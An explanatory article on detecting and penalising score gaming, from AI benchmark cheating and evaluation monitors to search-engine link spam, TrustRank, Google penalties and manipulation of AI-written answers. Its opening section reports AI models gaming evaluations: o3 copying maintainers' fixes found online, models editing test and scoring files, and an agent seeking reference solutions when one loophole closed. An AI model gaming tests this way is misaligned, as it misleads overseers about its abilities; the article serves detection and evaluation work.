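# Detecting and penalising the gaming of AI benchmarks and evaluation scores

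## What it means to game a score, and how rankings respond

In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government centre that tests AI models, asked OpenAI's o3 model to fix several hundred old bugs in open-source software. For two of them, o3 went online and read the maintainers' fix in a newer version of the software. Its repairs passed the tests, and CAISI found out only when it later searched its logs for cheating.

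Gaming a score means raising it without improving the quality or ability behind it. The practice is much older than AI. Website owners have gamed search engines since the 1990s, sellers game review sites, and contestants have gamed machine learning competitions. The people who run those rankings have responded with detectors and penalties. Companies that build AI models now compete on published test scores, so they face the same temptation. The model being tested can also game the test itself.

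### The parts of an AI test

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks entries by that score. The grader, which may be a program, another AI model or a person, decides whether an answer passes. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, compares the three kinds of grader: programs are fast and cheap but reject valid answers in an unexpected form; AI models handle varied answers but need checking against human judgement; and human experts are slow and expensive.

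The bugs that o3 repaired come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that grades each repair by running the library's own tests on the repaired code. A repair passes if the failing tests now succeed and nothing that worked before has broken. These tests can show that the code works, but not who worked out the repair.

Older benchmarks mostly scored a model's answers to questions, but many newer ones test agents. An agent is a language model that acts in repeated steps through tools such as a command line or a web browser. For example, it may open a file, run a program and use the result to choose the next step. Software called the harness gives the agent its task and tools, runs it and collects the result. Submitters usually wrap the model in their own code and instructions, called the scaffold, so a leaderboard rank reflects the performance of the model and scaffold together.

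A trajectory is the full record of one run, including the agent's reasoning, its actions and whatever the tools returned. The outcome is the state the run leaves behind. In Anthropic's example, an agent may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Checking only the outcome can miss gaming, as in o3's two runs, where the outcome was fine and only the trajectory revealed the gaming.

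### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 work on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart's Law* credits the better-known wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997. Her paper, *'Improving ratings'*, was about the auditing of British universities.

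Some of the damage needs no dishonesty at all. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, start from the simplest model, in which M is the measured score and G is the thing that the organisers care about:

M = G + noise

In any ranking based on an inexact measure, the top entries got there partly through ability and partly through luck, so on average they are less able than their scores suggest. If ability and luck both follow a bell curve and vary equally widely, an entry that scores 20 points above average is expected to be only 10 points above average in ability.

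Gaming is a form of what Manheim and Garrabrant call adversarial Goodhart, in which someone with their own goals breaks the link between a score and what it is meant to measure. They model a reward as an addition to what the entrant wants. The entrant starts with a private goal, G₀, and pursues G₀ + M once money or prestige depends on the score, M. The entrant can raise M by improving the system, which for an AI developer may take months of work and a great deal of computing, or by finding some other cause of high scores that the organisers overlooked, such as an answer file within the agent's reach. The standard illustration is a possibly apocryphal story from colonial India, in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

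The more depends on a score, the more entrants gain by looking for ways to raise it that the benchmark's designers overlooked. When some entrants exploit these, honest ones fall in the rankings without having become any worse, which gives them a reason to look too.

The damage from optimising a score depends on the gaps between the score and the goal, especially on how often very large gaps occur. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the tail of the distribution of these gaps determines whether pushing the score ever higher is useless for the true goal or harmful to it. Harm is more likely when the tail is long. A loophole that gives full marks to an agent that solved nothing creates about as large a gap as a benchmark can have, and strong competition for first place selects for entries that exploit such loopholes.

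Until recently, AI researchers treated the adversarial kind as a future problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studied what happens when a model trains against an imperfect automatic judge, set it aside because the models were "not powerful enough to implement adversarial strategies", but warned that later models might be. In January 2025, according to CAISI, researchers at the testing organisation METR saw models alter tests and scoring code to get a higher score.

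### Developer cheating, reward hacking and honest error

Developer cheating is gaming by the people who build or submit a system. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, removed an agent named OB-1 from its leaderboard because the company that made it, OpenBlock, had stored encrypted solutions inside it. Reward hacking is gaming by the model, which exploits a gap between the intended task and the way the grader scores it, without any person having to plan it. The model o3 was reward hacking when it looked up its two repairs.

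Contamination occurs when test questions or answers reach a model, either in its training data or while it takes the test. It can be deliberate, as when a developer arranges it or an agent searches for the answers. It can also be accidental, as when a program that gathers web pages for training collects a public answer file that nobody intended to use.

Honest error is distinct from gaming and can raise or lower a score. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, on the ddkang newsletter, describes a route-planning task in WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, where the grader accepted an agent's answer of "45 + 8 minutes" although the correct answer was 63 minutes. Anthropic describes an error that could lower a score. A task asked for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests checked one particular place, so an agent that saved it elsewhere could fail through no fault of its own.

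People also misread rules, or claim to have misread them. OpenBlock had changed the time limits in an earlier submission of OB-1 and, according to Terminal-Bench, said it hadn't known that this counted as cheating. The company resubmitted shortly afterwards. Outsiders have little evidence for judging such a claim, because the changed file looks the same whether the submitter meant to cheat or misread the rules.

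Organisations define "cheating" differently. Hamin and Edelman, who wrote up the findings of the American centre, CAISI, apply the term to any solution by a model that subverts the validity of the measurement, whether or not the model broke a stated rule. CAISI reasons that a test fails to measure what it should whenever a solution violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model understood. A loophole that only some models use also puts the others at a disadvantage. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) instead defines cheating as taking a shortcut that is outside the scope of the task or forbidden by the rules, and the label does not imply deceptive intent. Terminal-Bench uses "cheating" only for submitters and "reward hacking" when the model is at fault.

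The three usages classify the same run differently. The American centre counts o3's look-up as cheating, even though it had left internet access open so that agents could install software. Under the British definition, the classification would depend on the scope and rules of the task. Terminal-Bench would call the look-up reward hacking. Here "gaming" is the general term, and its two kinds are developer cheating and reward hacking. "Cheating" on its own appears only where an organisation uses it for its own findings.

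### From prevention to appeal

Anyone who runs a ranking can respond at five stages: prevent, detect, decide, penalise and hear an appeal.

Prevention includes clear rules, a test environment without leftover answers, and hidden tests, which determine the score and are never shown to the system under test. It can completely block a particular trick. In CAISI's logs, several models edited the test files of SWE-bench Verified, but this did not raise their scores because the harness restores those files before grading. Restrictions also hinder legitimate work. An agent without internet access cannot consult the documentation that a human programmer would use, and CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* warns that such restrictions can make a model look less capable than it would be in real use.

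To catch cheating that prevention missed, evaluators of agents usually use a monitor, a program or model that reads trajectories and flags suspected cases. CAISI gave its reviewer models a list of known tricks for each benchmark, examples of what to flag and what to ignore, and an "other" category for anything new. It deliberately made the reviewers overzealous at first, so they might flag every internet search. Human readers then checked the flags and tightened the criteria. When several reviewer models disagreed about a run, CAISI took that as a sign that the rule was unclear.

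A flag is only a suspicion, so someone has to check it. CAISI had people confirm every successful case it reported. Appeals matter more on a public leaderboard, where the decision also affects someone's reputation. Terminal-Bench requires trajectories for all passing runs, has a model judge read them, and lets submitters challenge the result. It has also promised to publish the judge so that submitters can check their entries before uploading them, though a dishonest submitter could also use it to practise evading detection.

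The mildest penalty is devaluation, which means ignoring the manipulated signal so that it neither helps nor harms the entry. For example, a search engine can stop counting a suspicious link. Devaluation doesn't require a finding of guilt, which is useful when a rival might have planted the signal. Demotion lowers the rank of the offending page or entry, which can leave the gamer worse off than before. For a single run of an agent, the common penalty is a score of zero, which Terminal-Bench applies to reward hacking. Removal takes the whole submission off the leaderboard. Terminal-Bench does this for developer cheating, and its team decides case by case whether the organisation may return. A ban shuts the entrant out of later rounds. Any of these penalties can also be made public, and Terminal-Bench named the agents and companies concerned and published their explanations.

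Whether a penalty deters depends on how often the detector works. Let a trick be worth B points, let p be the chance of getting caught, and let P be the loss on top of the forfeited gain. The expected profit from gaming is then

(1 − p) × B − p × P

With B at 10 points and p at 80%, an organiser who only takes the points back (P = 0) leaves the gamer an expected gain of 2 points. Gaming produces an expected loss only when P exceeds 2.5. This calculation applies to developers, who can weigh a ban against a sale. A model doesn't weigh its developer's reputation in the middle of a task, so penalties affect reward hacking mainly through what developers then change in training.

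### Counting a detector's mistakes

A false positive is an honest entry or run that the detector flags as gaming. A false negative is a case of gaming that it misses. Take an invented leaderboard with 1,000 passing runs, of which 50 owe their pass to gaming:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamed runs | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Honest runs | 20 | 930 | 950 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

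Precision is the share of a detector's flags that are correct, and recall is the share of gaming that it catches. If 40 of a detector's 60 flags are correct, its precision is 67%. If there were 50 cases of gaming in total, its recall is 80%. A stricter detector usually gains recall and loses precision, so overzealous reviewers make sense as a first pass but would be a poor basis for automatic bans.

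Precision also depends on how common gaming is. If only 5 of the 1,000 runs involve gaming, and the detector makes errors at the same rates, it catches 4 of them and still flags about 21 honest runs, so precision falls to 16%. A detector with acceptable precision on a benchmark where gaming is common can therefore flag mostly honest runs on one where gaming is rare.

In practice, nobody can confidently fill in the "not flagged" column. AISI estimated its monitor's false-negative rate using examples of cheating that people had already found by hand, and it calls its published counts lower bounds. This is right because testing on known examples measures recall for known tricks but gives little evidence of how well the monitor catches tricks nobody has spotted yet.

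### What keeping pace would mean

Four quantities would show whether detection and penalties are keeping pace with gaming. One is recall, the share of all gaming that is caught, including unfamiliar kinds. Organisers can estimate it by planting known cases among the entries, or by rechecking old results when a new trick is discovered. The second method needs records, such as the submitted trajectories that SWE-bench's organisers make public. CAISI notes that these let outsiders work out afterwards how much one newly discovered loophole had affected the leaderboard.

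Delay is the time from the first gamed entry to its discovery, and then to the correction of the ranking. Until then, customers and officials may base decisions on a false score. Even a detector that eventually catches every gamed entry can be too slow if models are replaced every few months.

Harm to honest entrants includes false positives, the time innocent submitters spend clearing themselves, and the marks honest agents lose when a restriction blocks legitimate work. Throwing out every unusual entry could catch nearly all gaming, but the ranking would then be of little use.

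It is hardest to establish whether gaming has fallen or only shifted to other tactics. Attempts and successes need separate counts, because CAISI found that failed attempts were much more common than successful ones on most of its benchmarks, and an attempt that fails on one test may succeed on the next. A drop in one tactic is weak evidence by itself that gaming has fallen. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by the coding-model developer Poolside, describes an agent that had been exploiting the local copy of a project. After Poolside cleaned up that copy, the agent searched for the reference solution online, so counting only the first tactic would have wrongly suggested that the gaming had stopped.

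## Search engines against link and content spam, 1998 to 2010

Website owners behaved much like Poolside's agent, moving to a new trick whenever search engines blocked an old one. Early search engines ranked pages mainly by the words on them. A typical scoring rule counted how often each word of a query appeared on a page and gave rare words more weight than common ones. Owners who wanted a high rank could easily raise their score because they also wrote the pages.

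Keyword stuffing means filling a page with popular words unrelated to its content, so that it matches more searches. Owners often made the extra words invisible to visitors. *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) gives the example of a pornography site that adds thousands of hidden keywords to its home page and then turns up in searches on other subjects. Researchers call pages like this web spam. Search companies employed specialists to find spam pages, which the engine then stopped crawling and indexing. Gyöngyi and colleagues describe this work as slow and very expensive, but say that search results would have become much worse without it.

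### PageRank and link farms

In 1998 Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and two Stanford colleagues described PageRank, which scores a page by the links that point to it. Owners can write whatever they like on their own pages, but they have less control over what other people link to. A link is worth more if it comes from a page with a high score, and less if that page links to many others. The PageRank of a page p is

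r(p) = α × Σ r(q) / ω(q) + (1 − α) / N

The sum covers every page q that links to p, ω(q) is the number of pages that q links to, N is the number of pages on the web, and α is usually 0.85. If someone follows a random link from the current page 85% of the time and otherwise jumps to a random page, r(p) is the share of time they spend on page p over a long period.

PageRank at first had a reputation for resisting spam, because a few extra links make little difference to scores across the web. Its weak point is the last term of the formula, which gives every page a minimum score of (1 − α) / N, because pages cost almost nothing to make. A link farm is a large group of worthless pages that pass their minimum scores to one target by linking to it. If the target links back to its k farm pages and to nothing else, its score is about 3.6 + 3.06k times the minimum. A farm of 1,000 pages therefore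 gives its target roughly 3,000 times the score of a page that nobody links to.

### Looking for pages that are far from normal

Spammers usually generated link-farm pages and keyword-stuffed pages with programs, which left traces. *Spam, Damn Spam, and Statistics* (Fetterly, Manasse and Najork, 2004) proposed finding spam by looking for statistical outliers. A related patent application by Manasse, Fetterly and Najork describes crawling a large set of pages, measuring how a property varies across them, and flagging the pages at the extremes.

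The properties included the links between pages, the text and how often it changed. Long website names full of dashes, dots and digits were a good sign of spam. So were sites whose pages all had nearly the same number of words, and pages whose content changed heavily between crawls. *Using Statistics to Detect Search Engine Optimization Spam* (besoftsolutions, 2011) reports that one of the two collections the researchers used had 150 million web addresses. They inspected 751 of its pages by hand and found that 61, or 8.1%, were spam.

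This method relies on spammers mass-producing pages with little care, and on legitimate pages rarely looking as strange. But a spammer can choose shorter names, vary the length of the pages and change them less often, all of which is easy to automate. And a legitimate parts catalogue might have thousands of nearly identical pages because the parts are nearly identical.

### Combining many weak signs

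A single sign of spam usually misses most spam pages or flags too many legitimate ones. In *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis*, Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues (2006) tested many signs and then combined them. They drew a random sample of 17,168 English pages from about 105 million that Microsoft's MSN Search had crawled in August 2004, and judged each one by hand. They labelled 2,364 (13.8%) as spam.

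Pages with 24 or more words in the title were more likely to be spam than not, but only 1.2% of all pages had such long titles. Repetition was a more useful sign. The researchers measured it by compressing each page, since repeated text adds little to the size of a compressed file. Of the pages that shrank to a quarter of their size or less, 70% were spam. But compression alone identified only 660 of the 2,364 spam pages and wrongly flagged 364 pages that were not spam.

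Other signs targeted the way spammers generate text. A program that picks words evenly from a dictionary uses too few very common words, such as "the". A spammer could get round this check by repeating one common word, so the researchers also counted how many different common words a page contained. A program that copies the normal frequencies of English words might pass both checks, but it would still put the words in an order that nobody would write. To catch this, the researchers estimated how often each run of three words occurs in a large collection of pages. They then scored a page with k such runs as

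score = −(1/k) × Σ log P(run)

where P(run) is the run's share of all three-word runs in the collection. A high score means that the page is full of unlikely runs. Spam was more common at both ends of the scale, probably because random text scores very high and repetitive text very low.

Some spammers were already using text that would pass a check on word order. Fetterly, Manasse and Najork (2005), in *Detecting Phrase-Level Duplication on the World Wide Web*, describe many spam pages from a handful of web servers in Germany. A program had assembled the pages from a large collection of grammatical German sentences. Each sentence looked natural, so the researchers searched instead for phrases repeated across many pages. This method would miss freshly written sentences, though those were expensive to produce in bulk at the time.

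Ntoulas and colleagues fed all their signs of spam into a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones. They used a decision tree, which is a flow chart of tests such as whether a page uses more than a certain share of the common words. Their best version combined the votes of ten trees, trained one after another with more weight on the pages that earlier trees had got wrong. They always tested the classifier on pages they had left out of training.

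The classifier caught 2,037 of the 2,364 spam pages, or 86.2%. The paper reports 526 errors, made up of 327 spam pages that the classifier missed and 199 legitimate pages that it flagged. Those 199 are only 1.3% of the legitimate pages in the sample, but the full crawl held about 57 million English pages, and at the same rate the classifier would flag some 660,000 legitimate ones. That made it better suited to choosing pages for staff to check than to removing pages automatically.

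The figures also overstate the classifier's likely performance in use, because the training and test pages both came from August 2004, before any spammer had reacted to it. The researchers expected its performance to fall over time and called the contest an "arms race". They admitted that spammers could easily get around some of the signs it relied on, for example by adding common words to meaningless text, but thought it would be hard to get around all of them at once. In their view, a search engine doesn't need to catch all spam, only enough to make spam more expensive than genuine content.

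### TrustRank

A link farm can raise a page's rank even when the page's text is ordinary. To deal with this, Gyöngyi and colleagues started from pages they knew were good and followed the links outwards. They relied on what they call approximate isolation, the idea that people who make good pages have little reason to link to spam. Spam pages often link to good ones, but this doesn't help the spam pages because, in this method, a page's outgoing links don't raise its own rank.

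The formula for TrustRank is almost the same as the one for PageRank:

t(p) = α × Σ t(q) / ω(q) + (1 − α) × d(p)

TrustRank differs from PageRank only in the last term. PageRank gives every page the same minimum score, while TrustRank divides the total of those scores among a small seed set of pages that a person has checked. If there are 100 good seeds, d(p) is 1/100 for each of them and zero for every other page. New farm pages therefore start with no score to pass on, however many there are.

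A web of five pages is enough to see the difference. A library and an honest shop link to each other. A spam shop has two farm pages, which link to it, and it links back to both. With α at 0.85 and five pages, the minimum PageRank is 0.15 / 5 = 0.03. If S is the spam shop's PageRank and F is that of each farm page, then

S = 0.85 × 2F + 0.03

F = 0.85 × S/2 + 0.03

Substituting the second equation into the first gives S = 0.081 / 0.2775, or about 0.292. For TrustRank, suppose a person has checked only the library.

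| Page | PageRank | TrustRank |
|---|---|---|
| Library (seed) | 0.200 | 0.541 |
| Honest shop | 0.200 | 0.459 |
| Spam shop | 0.292 | 0 |
| Each farm page | 0.154 | 0 |

The spam shop has the highest PageRank of the five pages but no TrustRank. Nobody has checked the honest shop, but it still scores well because the library links to it.

Gyöngyi and colleagues tested the method on the August 2003 index of the search engine AltaVista. They grouped its several billion pages into about 31 million sites. To find seeds from which trust would spread widely, they ran PageRank with the links reversed, which favours sites that lead to many others. Spam was common at the top of this list because some spammers had copied the entire Open Directory, a large public catalogue of websites. The researchers took the top 25,000 sites, dropped those that no major web directory listed, and examined 1,250 of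 the remaining 7,900 by hand. They kept only 178 as seeds, all controlled by a clearly identifiable organisation such as a university, government body or company.

For the test, they sorted all the sites by PageRank and divided them into 20 bands, each holding 5% of the total PageRank. They drew 50 sites from each band. Of these 1,000 sites, 748 were usable, including 135 spam sites. Spam made up almost 20% of the sites in the second-highest PageRank band and reached 50% in the ninth and tenth. When they sorted the sites by TrustRank instead, the top five bands had almost no spam. Spam sites from the second PageRank band fell by seven bands on average, while good sites mostly stayed where they were.

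These are good results for the top of the ranking, where most people look. Further down, TrustRank helped much less. About 86% of the sites in its ten highest bands were good, compared with 82% in the whole sample, and those bands held only 55% of the good sites. More than 13 million sites in the index had no incoming links, so TrustRank could not separate the good ones from the spam. The evaluation also depended on the judgement of the paper's first author, who classified the sites himself. He had watched search company experts at work beforehand, but he knew what result the method was supposed to produce.

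An honest site can also get a low score just because few seeds cover its subject, leaving it many links away from them. *Topical TrustRank* (2006) split the seeds by topic and calculated trust separately for each topic, which reduced the spam among top-ranked sites by up to 43.1% compared with ordinary TrustRank.

### Planted links and spam mass

TrustRank stops working well if spammers can get good pages to link to them. Gyöngyi and colleagues describe two ways spammers were already doing this. Spammers posted links on unmoderated message boards, and they built honey pots, which are pages that combine useful material, such as copies of software manuals, with hidden links to spam. People linked to the manuals, and their links raised the rank of the spam. Spammers also had plenty of time to study the method, because vitaplease, a member of the site owners' forum WebmasterWorld, summarised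 the TrustRank paper there on 23 March 2004, months before the conference that published it.

Suppose the spammer in the five-page web plants a link to the spam shop in the honest shop's customer comments. The honest shop now links to two pages, so half of the trust it passes on goes to the spam shop. The spam shop passes this trust to its farm pages, which pass it back, and its final score is 3.6 times the trust that came through the planted link. A farm can therefore multiply trust it receives from outside, although it can't create any. The spam shop's TrustRank rises from zero to 0.306, higher than the library's 0.235.

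A web this small exaggerates the danger. If the honest shop had a hundred links, the planted one would carry a hundredth of the trust instead of half. But Gyöngyi and colleagues' own seven-page example had a similar failure, where one link from a good page gave a bad page more trust than two of the four good pages received.

A page's spam mass is the amount of its PageRank that started at spam pages. One can calculate it with the same mathematics, because all PageRank begins as some page's minimum score and then travels along links. Becchetti (2007) similarly defines a page as spam if it gets a substantial part of its score from other spam pages.

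A search engine can't calculate spam mass exactly, because it doesn't know which pages are spam. It can, however, calculate how much of a page's score started at pages it knows to be good, and treat the rest as suspicious. For the five-page web with the planted link, the exact shares and the estimates come out as follows, if the library is the only page known to be good:

| Page | PageRank | True share from spam | Estimated share from spam |
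|---|---|---|---|
| Library | 0.067 | 0% | 30% |
| Honest shop | 0.087 | 0% | 54% |
| Spam shop | 0.425 | 69% | 86% |
| Each farm page | 0.211 | 73% | 88% |

The estimate still identifies the spam shop after the planted link has defeated TrustRank, because most of the shop's score comes from its farm. But it also attributes more than half of the honest shop's score to spam, only because nobody has checked it. The method needs a long list of known good pages and a high threshold for suspicion. A spammer can get below the threshold by collecting more links from honest pages, or by making the farm smaller and accepting a lower rank.

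### Removing BMW by hand

Doorway pages are pages full of keywords that a site shows to search engines, while [sending] human visitors somewhere else.

Matt Cutts, an engineer on Google's web spam team, announced in *Ramping up on international webspam* that Google had removed BMW's German site, bmw.de, from its index. *Google Puts the Brakes On BMW's Ranking* (Bailor, 2006) dates the post to a Saturday, which was 4 February 2006. Google had caught the car maker showing its crawler pages of text that kept repeating words such as "Neuwagen", German for "new car", while a visitor's browser immediately loaded a completely different page. The Register's *BMW and Ricoh Germany delisted from Google* (2006) explained the trick.

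Cloaking means showing a search engine one page and visitors another, and a detector that reads only the crawler's copy can miss it. Ntoulas and colleagues mention a method that compares several copies of the same page. The method works only if the site does not recognise the detector's visits, and it must allow for harmless differences, since some sites send search engines a plain copy only to save bandwidth.

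BMW denied misleading anyone. According to The Irish Times' *Google removes BMW from results*, the company said that its doorway page for used cars simply took people to its used-car pages. Osborne Clarke's *BMW site blacklisting raises issues* reports that Netbooster, the agency that built the doorway pages, argued that search engines could not otherwise read the site because it was in Java. Both points may be true, but neither addresses Google's complaint, because Google's rule prohibited showing search engines different content from what users see, wherever the visitor ended up. The repeated keywords could also rank BMW above competitors that did not use them.

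Google said that before restoring the site, it would probably want to know who had created the pages and have some assurance that they would not come back. BMW took down the redirecting pages, and *BMW.de website back on Google's approved list*, from Just Auto, reported that bmw.de was in the index again by the following Wednesday. Google had removed another car maker, which Cutts did not name, for 30 days because of hidden text on its European site.

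Many commenters on Cutts's follow-up post, *Recent reinclusions*, thought that BMW had received special treatment. One said that Google had banned their site for five months without explanation, and another had asked for reinstatement in November and was still waiting for a reply. The comments don't show whether those sites had broken the rules. Other commenters pointed out that small sites didn't have their offences reported around the world.

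Cutts replied that not all penalties last 30 days, and that Google had begun to email some site owners about violations. He also acknowledged a trade-off between removing spam and keeping sites that many users look for. Someone who searches for BMW expects to find BMW, so a long ban on a famous site harms users as well as the offender. A small shop lacks this protection because few people will notice that it has gone. From 2011 onwards, Google's automated penalties applied to far more sites than its staff could review individually.

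## Search penalties and fake-review filters, 2011 to 2026

During the 2010 Christmas season, the American department store chain J.C. Penney came first on Google for "dresses", "bedding", "area rugs" and many other searches. It ranked above Samsonite's own site for "Samsonite carry on luggage". In *The Dirty Little Secrets of Search* (2011), David Segal of The New York Times describes asking the search consultant Doug Pierce to find out why. Pierce found 2,015 pages, many of them unrelated to clothes, that linked to the store from phrases such as "evening dresses" and "little black dress".

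Segal took the findings to Google, whose staff then demoted the store by hand. Its average position for 59 searches dropped from 1.3 on 1 February 2011 to 52 on 10 February. J.C. Penney denied arranging the links and fired its search consultancy. Matt Cutts, the Google engineer who had announced BMW's removal, told Segal that Google had caught the store breaking its rules three times before, most recently in November 2010. Each time Google had lowered the store's results but had not later checked whether the violations had stopped.

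### Panda and Penguin

Google released Panda, an automated penalty for low-quality sites, in February 2011. It mainly targeted content farms, companies that published huge numbers of cheap articles on whatever people were searching for. Older classifiers looked for repetitive or meaningless text, but content-farm articles were grammatical and on topic. Google's engineers told Wired that they had asked outside raters whether they would trust various sites with their credit card details, or follow the sites' advice on medicine for their children. They then trained a classifier to find measurable features that separated the trusted sites from the others.

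Google said Panda noticeably affected 11.8% of searches in the United States. Panda rated whole sites, so a large number of weak pages could lower the ranking of good pages on the same site.

Penguin followed in April 2012 and demoted sites for keyword stuffing and link schemes like J.C. Penney's. Google estimated that it affected about 3.1% of searches in English. For its first four years, Penguin reassessed sites only when Google ran it again. Google did not run it between late 2014 and September 2016, so a site could stay demoted for almost two years after its owner had removed every bought link.

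### Why Google stopped demoting sites for bad links

Penguin also created a new way to cheat. Once bad links could lower a site's rank, people could plant them to harm a competitor. Suppose that planting the links costs a rival c, that they trigger a demotion with probability p, and that the demotion is worth G to the rival. The attack pays on average when

p × G > c

If planted links have a 10% chance of getting a rival site penalised, and the penalty would be worth $5,000 to the attacker, planting them is worthwhile when they cost less than $500. Site owners often reported such attacks, while Google said successful ones were rare. Outsiders could do little to settle the question because they couldn't tell from a link who had paid for it.

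| Google's response | If the owner bought the links | If a rival planted them |
|---|---|---|
| Count the links | Site rises | Site rises |
| Demote the site | Site falls | Site falls |
| Devalue the links | No effect | No effect |

In October 2012 Google gave site owners a partial defence, a tool for listing links they wanted it to ignore. Victims still had to notice the attack and list the links themselves. In September 2016 Google changed Penguin to devalue spam links instead of demoting the whole site. Penguin also began to run continuously, which ended the long waits between updates.

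Devaluation stops rivals from harming a site by planting links to it, but it is a weaker deterrent than a penalty. It sets the penalty P to zero in the earlier formula for the expected profit from gaming, so a buyer whose links fail loses only what they cost. A site whose rank depended on bought links will still fall when Google stops counting them. Removing the links afterwards may not help, because the site has lost whatever benefit they gave it, according to Google's documentation as quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google September 2026 Spam Update Is Done Rolling Out* (2026).

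Google reserved demotion for cases that its staff judge individually, and it calls these penalties manual actions. The site's owner receives a notice and, after fixing the problem, can file a reconsideration request asking Google to review the site again. Owners have no such procedure when an automated system lowers their site's rank. According to the same documentation, the site's ranking may improve once the systems have learned "over a period of months" that it complies.

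### SpamBrain and a year of product searches

In 2022 Google publicly named SpamBrain, a machine-learning system it had used against spam since 2018. That December it used SpamBrain to find both sites that bought links and sites that existed mainly to sell them, and it devalued the links. Google claimed that SpamBrain caught five times as many spam sites in 2022 as in 2021. Better detection or more spam could explain the increase, and the figure does not measure how many spam sites SpamBrain missed or how many honest ones it flagged.

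Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) provide independent evidence in *Is Google Getting Worse?* on whether the effects of enforcement last. They wrote 7,392 queries such as "best headphones" and "best anvils" and collected the top 20 results from Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo. They got Google's results through Startpage, a privacy service that passes them on. They first collected results in August 2022, then did so about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023, a period with eleven substantial updates to Google's ranking.

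The researchers counted affiliate links, which earn a site a commission when a reader clicks through or buys the product. These links reward anyone who can get a worthless list of products to the top of the search results, though honest reviewers may use them too. For comparison, the researchers ran the same queries on ChatNoir, an academic search engine that ranks pages by their words alone. They also manually categorised the sites that appeared most often.

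| | Google | Bing | DuckDuckGo | ChatNoir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result pages with affiliate links | 29% | 42% | 41% | 18% |
| Most frequent sites classed as spam | 9% | 23% | 31% | 3% |

In a large collection of popular English-language pages, only 2.35% had affiliate links. Searches for product reviews should return a higher share, so ChatNoir, a simple search engine, is a fairer comparison than the whole collection. But its lower figures don't prove that a simple engine resists spam better, because few spammers target it.

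Across millions of results from the commercial engines, pages nearer the top had, on average, more affiliate links and more repetitive text. The researchers stress that these averages can't predict the rank of any single page. The averages also don't show that the links or the repetition caused the high ranks.

Bevendorff and colleagues conclude that Google's updates had a noticeable but mostly short-lived effect. Spam sites often disappeared from the results immediately after an update or within two weeks, and most had shut down by the end of the study. The August and September 2022 updates removed several spam sites completely. But pages with many affiliate links slowly recovered between updates, and larger review farms, which mass-produce shallow product lists, often disappeared only temporarily.

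Press coverage made the findings sound worse than they were. Search Engine Roundtable (2024), a trade news site, pointed out that the researchers had seen Google improve somewhat on affiliate spam during the year. Bing started out worse but improved more. Among its pages with the most affiliate links, the number of those links per page fell by almost 70% between February and August 2023. But the vocabulary of the results became more repetitive on all three engines over the same year, so less affiliate spam did not clearly mean better pages.

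The study covers only one kind of search, which attracts a lot of spam because the reader is about to spend money. Its judgements about spam are also uncertain. Two authors classified the sites independently and agreed on 76% of them. Most of the disagreements they describe were about whether a site was a review farm or belonged in a better or worse category.

### Machine-written pages

Researchers had caught the German spam pages of 2005 by their repeated phrases, but language models later made it possible to produce fresh sentences with almost no effort. In March 2024 Google responded with a policy against "scaled content abuse", its term for generating many pages mainly to manipulate rankings. Google's current rules apply to such content "no matter how it's created", so Google doesn't have to prove that a machine wrote the text. But it must judge whether the pages are useful to readers,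 which is harder to measure than repetition.

Google said in April 2024 that this policy and a change to its ranking had together cut low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 45%. Outsiders can't check the figure because Google did not publish the data behind it. The marketing firm Graphite estimated in *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025) that AI wrote about half of newly published English-language articles, but only about 14% of those that ranked in Google's results. If this is roughly right, most machine-written articles don't rank well in search. But the estimate relies on a detector of AI text, and such detectors make mistakes. It also counts useful articles together with spam.

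Google has stepped up its enforcement since then. Its public list of ranking updates includes one spam update in 2025, which began on 26 August and took almost 27 days, and four in 2026, in March, June, August and September. The March update took less than 20 hours, while the September one took two weeks. The list doesn't show how much spam Google removed. When Search Engine Roundtable asked what share of searches the September update had affected, Google declined to say, although it had published such figures for Panda and Penguin.

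Search Engine Journal's *Prediction*, an October 2026 column by a consultant who helps penalised sites recover, quotes Google's Gary Illyes as saying scaled content is becoming a bigger problem than link spam. The columnist considers mass-produced AI text the most common cause of the penalties she has seen in 2026. Her clients are sites that have already lost traffic, so her cases can't show how many similar sites avoided a penalty. Some sites have invented authors with false qualifications and AI-generated portraits, which Google's guidance now treats as a sign of a low-quality page.

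### Steering AI-written answers

Google now often puts an AI Overview, an answer written by a language model, above its list of links. The model bases its answer on pages that the search system retrieves, so a company can try to influence the answer by changing the information about it on those pages, even if few people visit them.

*GEO: Generative Engine Optimization* (Aggarwal et al., 2024) tested how rewriting web pages changed the share of a model's answer that drew on them. Adding quotations, statistics and references raised a page's share by up to 40%, while keyword stuffing helped little or not at all. Pages gained from added statistics whether or not the statistics made them more useful, so a spammer could benefit from adding them for show, just as an honest writer could from adding them to inform readers.

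According to the Search Engine Journal column, several companies now openly sell mentions in articles and places in "best of" lists, usually without labelling them as paid. Other companies publish their own lists and rank themselves first. The columnist's research suggests that Google has begun to give these self-promotional lists less influence in AI Overviews, but no independent study has confirmed this.

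Google's link rules cover a paid mention if it includes a link that passes on ranking credit. A mention without a link can still influence a language model, and a detector that checks only links would miss it. On 15 May 2026 Google clarified that its spam policies also apply to attempts to manipulate AI-generated answers. The June spam update followed this clarification (Search Engine Journal, 2026), but Google hasn't reported how many such attempts it has caught.

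### Borrowed reputations and the European Commission

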